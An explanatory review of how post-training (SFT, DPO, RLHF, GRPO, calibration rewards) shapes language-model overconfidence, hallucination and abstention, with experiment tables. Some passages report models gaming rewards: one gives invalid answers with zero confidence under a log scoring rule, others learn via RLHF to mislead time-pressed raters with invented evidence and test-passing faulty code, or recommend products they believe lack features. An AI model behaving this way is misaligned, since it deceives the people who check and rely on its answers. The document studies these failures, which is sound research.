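The researchers attribute much of the increase to DPO, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model more certain, even when the model lacks the relevant fact. This argument considers each comparison in isolation. The formula for the optimum shows that if raters disagree about similar answers, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. The argument applies best when training passes repeatedly over a set of comparisons that each have one fixed winner. In such a test, Mistral 7B's confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With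 a cap on the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

Rewarding correct answers can also inflate a model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 88% to above 98%. Accuracy also improved, but the model became overconfident even when it was wrong.

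### Confidence stated in words

When a model writes that it is 90% sure, that figure is part of its answer, so training can change it separately from the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Their own test gave a less favourable result. They showed each model one MMLU option at a time and asked how likely it was to be right. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. But three of every four options were wrong, so a model that said 90% to everything would have an ECE of 0.65. The test mainly measures how readily a model endorses a wrong answer it is shown, rather than its confidence in the answer it would choose.

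The models were also more confident in an answer when the chat format attributed it to the assistant instead of the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. Attributing the answer to the user lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, so a user can get a better-calibrated estimate by pasting an answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct.

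Reward models may be one source of overconfident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models used in RLHF favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of how good the answers were. If the same wrong answer gets a higher reward with a stated confidence of 95% than with 50%, training will raise stated confidence without improving accuracy. They reduced calibration error with two methods, one that included confidence scores in the reward model's training and another that adjusted each reward according to whether it was above or below a running average of past rewards. Both methods performed about as well as ordinary RLHF in other respects.

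In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements a much higher average score (4.03) than emphatic (0.82) or hedged ones (−1.86). Even at β = 1, that gap would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a hedged one by about 360. The language models still used emphatic phrases more often than hedging ones at the highest temperature setting.

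Plain wording can be better when an answer is correct, since a hedge makes it less useful. People in the same study relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedged ones less than 10% of the time. But a reward model that can't check the facts can't give a plain statement a lower score for being false.

### Are current commercial models overconfident?

Tests of recent commercial models give conflicting results, and none includes the base model, so they can't isolate the effect of training. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for answers, once with clean material and once with the evidence buried. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from a prediction market. The table covers only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

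| Test | Model | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, clean | GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Search, buried | GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Prediction market | GPT-5.2 | 104 | 95.9% | 33.7% |
| Prediction market | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer in the search test a confidence of 90% or more, so its confidence scores hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version and slightly overconfident on the other. The prediction-market results are less reliable. According to the paper's summary, models were wrong 15 to 32% of the time at this confidence level, which is inconsistent with 33.7% being right.

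Models were better calibrated in other tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, two models had better Brier scores than a human tester. The best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model, but its ECE was 0.27.

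The same company's models can therefore look well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and it was highly overconfident. Some of that is a selection effect, because a model that chooses problems by its own estimated chance of success will tend to pick those where the estimate is too high. It usually gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems.

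With enough labelled examples, a developer can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.329 on a humour dataset. Adjusting the temperature lowered it to 0.136, and Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, lowered it to 0.031. But the Brier score after Platt scaling was still 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by claiming 50% confidence every time, so the corrected confidence was close to accuracy on average but not very informative about which answers were correct.

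### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can instead reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, a reward for correctness alone encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

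c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose the answer has a true probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

p − p · (1 − q)² − (1 − p) · q²

A scoring rule can give a model an average score of 2pq − q², where p is the probability that its answer is right and q is the confidence it claims. This score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². At p = 0.6, claiming 60% scores 0.36 on average, while claiming 100% scores 0.20. A rule that gives the highest average score for stating the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

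Not every proper scoring rule has that second property. The logarithmic rule replaces the squared error with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With equal weights on the two terms, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, even if the model reports its confidence honestly. The model can get zero by writing an answer it knows is wrong and claiming 0% confidence. An honest attempt earns a higher expected reward than that only if it is at least about 65% likely to be right.

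*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports an experiment where this happened. On a toy task with low chances of success, the model trained with the logarithmic rule gave an invalid answer nearly every time and reported zero confidence in it. Its ECE was zero, the best possible score, but its accuracy was also zero. The model trained with the Brier rule got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02.

On real problems, calibration rewards may still reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, existing methods of this kind improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but made it less accurate. The model's starting point before reinforcement learning also matters. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a round of SFT first. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a target confidence based partly on how often the model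 got that question right and partly on whether that answer was right. Across five reinforcement learning methods and 16 benchmarks, this step improved calibration and better separated right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy. One likely reason it helps is that a model that always claims 95% confidence never samples a lower figure for the reward to reinforce.

*CALIBER* (2026) has the model estimate its confidence twice, before and after it reasons. It trains the first estimate on the success rate across a group of attempts and the second on whether the particular answer was right. A system could use the early estimate to decide whether a question is worth a long attempt.

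### When every sample agrees

Narrowing also undermines a common way to detect hallucinations, which is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that is making up a date will often give a different one each time. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) measure this disagreement with semantic entropy. They group sampled answers by meaning and take the logarithm of the effective number of groups. Nakkiran and colleagues describe semantic entropy as closely related to their own measure. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, even if they are wrong.

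In the earlier example, the misconception had a probability of 50%, so ten samples would all repeat it about 0.1% of the time. Sharpening with γ = 3 raises this to about 8%, and γ = 10 raises it to about 94%. When all ten samples repeat the misconception, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a fact that the model always gets right.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts a model's wrong default answer as a self-consistent error when 15 samples all agree with it. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the relative probabilities of tokens, so some of that agreement comes from the sampling settings.

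Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples from a post-trained model for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten fell into a single group for 40% of the questions when sorted by shared wording, and for 79% when sorted by embeddings. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that they rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods that rely on disagreement between samples must score exactly 0.5 on the 40% of questions with a single group, because they give every answer the same rating. The randomness of individual tokens was still a weak signal on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.60.

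TruthfulQA is a severe test because a model may repeat common misconceptions even without narrowing. Liu's comparisons of models before and after post-training give more direct evidence. Samples from the base version of Qwen3-14B all agreed on 1% of questions, while samples from the post-trained version all agreed on 28.5%. The figure was only 5.5% for a small Llama model and 0.5% for Tülu 3, so the loss of variety depends heavily on how developers train a model.

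Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. They resampled mainly confident errors, which are the hardest for this method to catch, and at a temperature of 0.7 the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of those cases. Token randomness is not a reliable substitute on every task. Liu found that it scored 0.72 on school mathematics but 0.52 over all of TruthfulQA. In mathematics, answering only the half of the questions with the least randomness raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. An outside check, such as a search for the claimed fact, does not depend on the model giving different answers when resampled.

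## Which rewards teach a model to admit ignorance, and which teach it to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Whether a model guesses like this or answers "I don't know" depends largely on how its training scored "I don't know".

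### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that SFT can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a contractor writes an example answer that includes an obscure chemist's date of birth. If the model already has that date stored, the example teaches it to report stored facts. If it doesn't, the example teaches it to produce a plausible date whenever someone asks for one. The contractor can't see whether the model has the date, and changing the answer to "I don't know" risks teaching a model that does have it to withhold it.

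Reinforcement learning could avoid this problem because it scores the model's own answers. If right answers earn a reward and wrong ones a penalty, the model can learn to answer only when it is likely to be right, and nobody has to find out beforehand what it knows.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested the first half of the argument on Llama 2 7B with trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by drawing 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then trained three copies of the model with SFT. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it answered new questions wrongly more often when they were less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" only to unfamiliar questions, and it did the same with unfamiliar new questions. The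 third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on random questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

In one version of a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on data in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model split its probability between B and C, whatever the right answer was. The researchers explain that a model can lower its training loss on questions it can't answer by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. If those answers are confident and detailed, the model's made-up answers will be too.

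SFT on new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated a 2024 experiment by Gekhman's team. They asked a small Qwen model each question 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and called a fact known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it memorised the unknown ones. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

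To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning as many about places with codes lowered it by no more than four. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to say that Milan is too.

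They treat this as evidence against Schulman's explanation, because training on either set of places taught the model to answer questions it hadn't known. But they measured only questions the model used to get right, while Schulman's argument concerns questions it could never answer, which Kang and colleagues tested directly. A model could both get the first kind wrong and guess at the second.

Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier snapshot's token probabilities cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This penalty is a form of KL divergence, so the KL penalty in RLHF might protect stored facts in a similar way, but Kaplan and colleagues tested theirs only in SFT. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also protected old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new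 ones.

### Why base models invent facts

Base models make up facts before any fine-tuning. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often this happens. In Kalai and colleagues' example of this limit, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof uses an old statistical result, that the share of a sample made up of items seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of those in fresh text should be new to the model. A model that matches the text must therefore give unseen statements about 20% of the probability it assigns to birthday statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so nearly all of that probability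 goes to false statements.

This argument assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so the model can't work them out from patterns in the text. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, although errors would only make the problem worse. Finally, it assumes that the model is calibrated, in a weaker sense than having its confidence match its accuracy. The model is calibrated in this sense if all the statements to which it gives more than a certain small probability have a total probability equal to their total share of real text.

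Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version:

error rate ≥ 2m − v/e − δ

Here m is the share of statements the model gets wrong when its probabilities are used to sort them into true and false. Half of the statements are true ones from the text, and half are random errors. The ratio v/e is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, about 1/364 for birthdays, and δ is the gap in calibration. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, m is one half, and a calibrated model will be wrong nearly every time.

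A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the formula. Such a model gives all its probability to a phrase that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1. Since m is about one half, the lower limit on the error rate falls to roughly zero. Kalai and Vempala's original version left out both prompts and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues include them, but their proof implies a high error rate only if the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. Post-training can break that match by making "I don't know" far more common than in ordinary writing, so the proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished chatbot.

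Kalai and colleagues also cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Reducing errors may therefore require some loss of variety, although a model can also lose variety by settling on a wrong answer.

### When guessing pays

According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations persist after post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

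Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets ten of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers lose nothing, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70, despite making 30 false statements. A developer who chooses between models by these scores will pick the one that guesses.

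Charging for errors reverses the result. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it would score 0.6, so it should answer. In the example with 100 questions, the model that guesses now scores −20, and the one that abstains still scores 60.

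More generally, let R, W and A be the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and abstaining. Answering pays when

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

This threshold lets us compare rewards from different experiments. Kang and colleagues used the two quiz rewards in the table below. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the binary and ternary rewards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used the last reward in the table, which gives credit for any answer that a checker can't contradict.

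| Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual benchmark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Penalty with t = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| First quiz reward | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Second quiz reward | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Ternary | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| No contradiction found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A penalty for errors doesn't discourage guessing if abstaining is penalized just as much, as in the first quiz reward and the binary reward. A threshold works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is 95% sure of a misconception will still repeat it under most of these rewards.

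### Testing the thresholds

The two quiz rewards differ only in the score for abstaining, which is −3 under the first and zero under the second. With four options, a random guess earns −1.75 on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining under the first reward and worse under the second. As this predicts, Kang and colleagues found that when questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward guessed more and models trained with the second abstained more, on both multiple-choice and trivia questions.

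Wei and colleagues ran a larger test with GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. Another language model marked the answers. The table gives average results on CRAG and three other question sets when the model had no access to documents. The last column covers answers that were neither right nor wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
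|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with some "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

As expected from Schulman's argument, SFT on true answers made the model answer every question and get more of them wrong. The binary reward produced the most right answers, but also more wrong ones than before training. The ternary reward cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point.

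To create the "I don't know" labels, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question before training and used the label if all of them were wrong. The model trained on these labels abstained nearly as often as the ternary one but got far fewer questions right. This supports the second half of Schulman's argument, that reinforcement learning is better at teaching a model when to answer. The excessive abstention also spread to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the model trained on these labels abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, while the ternary model got 84.6% right.

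GRPO, by contrast, compares the model's current answers with one another. Under the ternary reward, abstaining scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This applies the 50% threshold to each question separately. Under the binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions both get −1, so a group containing only those two can't teach the model to prefer abstaining.

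DPO did much worse, even though Wei and colleagues trained it on pairs that ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. When the models could read documents, the average error rate was 51.1% after DPO and 18.8% after GRPO with the ternary reward. Collecting new pairs from the latest model brought DPO's rate down to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These are the results on CRAG with documents.

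| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (ternary) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first row to the third halves the errors and lowers the share of right answers by less than four points. The last step removes more right answers than wrong ones, 6.1 points compared with 3.6. That is about what we would expect if the model stopped giving answers it was between 50 and 75% sure of.

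Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of zero for abstaining, but they measure success as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If users valued an abstention half as much as a right answer, the +0.5 reward would score about two points higher than the zero reward. The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it should be higher for medical advice than for a pub quiz.

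The method of marking answers matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked answers during training with a simple rule-based program, the error rate on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but only because the model abstained on almost every question and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the program rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made every attempt seem too risky.

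### Paying for answers without errors

Trivia questions have short answers that a program or another model can mark, but many chatbot answers run to several paragraphs. Chen and colleagues took factual requests from real chatbot conversations and collected web pages about each one in advance. During training, a language model compared the whole answer with passages from those pages and gave it a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

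"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. Based on the reward alone, a model with any doubt should abstain. The KL penalty works against this because, at the optimum, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. Training should therefore remove wrong answers without favouring abstentions over right ones. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

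They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The figures below are rounded, and some are calculated from others in the paper.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

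When Chen and colleagues told the model to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training. It hadn't lost or gained knowledge, and the fall in errors came from choosing which questions to answer.

In biographies, training reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The claims the model left out were mostly false. Across two tests of long answers, the share of wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

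Rewarding the model for the percentage of its claims that the web pages supported worked less well than the all-or-nothing reward. The error rate in long answers fell to 40.6%, but the model also learned to write safe generalities. Its win rate in comparisons judged by a language model dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%, whereas the all-or-nothing reward kept it at 53.9%. With β = 0.001, the all-or-nothing reward taught one model to give very short, uninformative answers, but raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

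### The hallucination tax

Most RLVR scores answers the way the usual benchmark does. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this affects how often a model abstains. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them unanswerable questions, such as problems missing a necessary number. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

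An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and on 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or less after training. Shi and colleagues call this drop in abstention the hallucination tax.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. For these, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the models trained with and without these unanswerable problems.

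| Model | Abstains, unanswerable mathematics | Abstains, unanswerable factual questions | Right, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

On these unanswerable questions, every reply other than "I don't know" counts as an error, even one that points out the missing number. By this strict measure, the first model's error rate on the mathematics problems fell from 99% to 19%. Accuracy fell more on a set of harder competition problems, where the four models lost between three and ten points.

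All the answerable questions in Shi and colleagues' tests were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, even easy ones, would score 100% on their factual test. Shi and colleagues interpret the factual results as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the test can't distinguish this from abstaining on all factual questions. The 91.3% abstention rate on school mathematics in Wei and colleagues' experiment shows that abstention can spread to a subject where a model used to do well.

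The mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems also sets a threshold for abstaining. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If 10% are, abstaining earns an average reward of 0.10, and answering earns 0.90 times the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. The model should then abstain when that chance is below about 11%. If half are unanswerable, abstaining always earns at least as much as answering. Shi and colleagues did find that a half-and-half mixture reduced accuracy. The first Qwen model's average score on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

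These rewards all affect whether the model answers. Rewards for honest confidence, such as RLCR, instead train a model to answer every time and say how sure it is.

### When raters can't check the claim

Rewards based on human preference can teach a model either to admit ignorance or to guess, depending on whether raters notice wrong answers. If raters check every claim, "I don't know" should beat a false date, and RLHF can teach the model to abstain. If they can't check, a false date looks the same as a true one and earns the same reward.

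If raters who can't check answers prefer a specific answer to "I don't know" 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the specific answer 0.85 points higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the specific answer over "I don't know" by nearly 5,000. This rewards guessing more strongly than the usual benchmark does, because a guess with no chance of being right scores as well as the truth, while on a benchmark it would score no better than abstaining.

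Rewards favor guessing less when raters check some of the claims. Suppose raters check a share k of claims, always choose correctly when they do, and otherwise prefer an answer to "I don't know" 70% of the time. A false answer then beats "I don't know" in 0.7 × (1 − k) of comparisons, so it gets the higher score unless raters check at least 29% of claims. If they check half, a true answer beats "I don't know" 85% of the time and a false one does so 35% of the time. With reward scores that match those shares, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model is more than about 26% sure.

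The 70% figure is invented, but some evidence suggests that preference rewards favor guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which annotators often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the OpenAssistant reward model also gave hedged answers lower scores. InstructGPT's lower hallucination rate came from tasks where raters could compare an answer with a supplied text, which is much easier than checking a claim about the world.

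Chen and colleagues tested a similar reward, in which a language model scored each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward raised the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%, although it slightly lowered the error rate on short questions. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1. The scoring model could give a well-written answer a high score despite a false detail, just as a hurried human rater might.

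In Wei and colleagues' experiment, RLHF raised Llama's error rate from 53.1% to 57.8% when the model had no documents and lowered it from 54.1% to 49.6% when it had them. We can't tell from one set of training runs what RLHF does in general, because the outcome depends on the preferences the reward model learned.

Careful raters may not be enough, because the reward model can lack the relevant facts too. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score biographies and plot summaries, using an automatic fact-checker that gave 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one. The first was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which included true claims unfamiliar to the reward model's base model, Llama 2 7B. It learned that unfamiliar claims often score well, so it greatly overrated them in new answers. The second was trained on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, whose unfamiliar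 claims were mostly false, and it avoided this mistake. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model produced far fewer false claims and about as many true ones.

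## Has hallucination been trained out?

Released models now hallucinate less in many tests, but they haven't stopped. Developers have lowered the rates by changing several things at once, so their figures don't show what RLHF contributed. Research on models' inner workings also suggests that post-training mostly teaches a model when to hold back a guess, and that the model can still make one.

### InstructGPT, read two ways

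People cite InstructGPT both as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination and as evidence that it makes hallucination worse, and each reading is right about one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues found about half as much invented information in the finished models' answers as in GPT-3's. OpenAI's announcement post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also includes results for the models after SFT but before reinforcement learning. The table gives the post's results, combined across model sizes.

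| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

SFT cut how often the models invented information by about 80%. RLHF then more than doubled that rate, though it remained less than half of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat misconceptions, SFT slightly lowered the score and RLHF doubled it. RLHF therefore made the models invent information more often but repeat misconceptions less often.

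The paper gives a hallucination rate of 21% for the finished models, while the post gives 17.2%. Ouyang and colleagues trained two variants with RLHF, which might account for the difference, but neither the paper nor the post explains it.

The figures for made-up information cover only tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising a document. Such tasks made up about 9% of the prompts OpenAI used to train its reward model.

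Longer answers also do worse if one invented detail counts against the whole answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being invented, an answer with four claims has an 8% chance of containing an invention, and an answer with nine claims has a 17% chance. Those are almost exactly the rates before and after RLHF. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model was giving very short or broken answers. So RLHF may have made the answers longer without making each claim less reliable, but we would need to count the claims to know.

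Many TruthfulQA questions were selected because GPT-3 got them wrong, which explains part of the RLHF models' improvement. On the remaining questions, their advantage was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant. But one of the smallest RLHF models did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model hedged, saying that there was no clear answer, then cited unnamed, made-up experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. They also think the model learned to hedge because they had told raters to reward humility.

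### More convincing without being more correct

A model can learn to get false answers past raters even when they do try to check.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers to the reading questions with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty code that passed the simple tests people tried.

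Careful raters therefore don't fully solve the problem. Training favours whatever passes the raters' checks, so the checks need to be hard to pass with a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' raters worked under time pressure, and the effect could be smaller with more time or better tools.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) asks a different question, which is whether a model's claims still depend on what it believes. The paper's index compares p, the probability that the model privately gives a statement, with c, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it doesn't:

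index = 1 − |correlation of p and c|

Liang and colleagues' index measures how little a model's claims depend on the probability it assigns to their being true. A model that asserts only what it rates as likely scores near 0. So does one that consistently asserts what it rates as unlikely, because its claims still depend on that probability. A model that makes claims regardless of the probability scores near 1. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF raised the index. The model could still assign a low probability that a product had a feature and recommend the product anyway.

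A high index doesn't mean that more of a model's claims are false. A shopping assistant that recommends nearly everything will score close to 1 even if most of the products are good. But users have no way to learn what a high-scoring model believes, and more knowledge won't make its claims more reliable.

### Rates in released models

The clearest reversal came in April 2025, when OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures that models answer from memory. The last column assumes that both published rates cover all the questions.

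| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. The table fits this. The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1, but was right on only 64% of the questions it attempted, compared with 75% for o1. OpenAI attributed part of o4-mini's higher hallucination rate to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

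The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports that OpenAI published no PersonQA results for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. It also lists a model that adds unsupported information to only about 0.6% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. That figure and o3's 33% measure very different abilities, because a model writing a summary is given the facts.

OpenAI reported that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and that responses with at least one major factual error fell by 44%, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). Later versions didn't improve steadily, according to figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card reported by the news site Aigazine. An AI model with web access graded the responses.

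| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ because one response can contain dozens of claims. A company can truthfully say the last model is wrong less than 1% of the time even though users find a serious error in about one response in 17.

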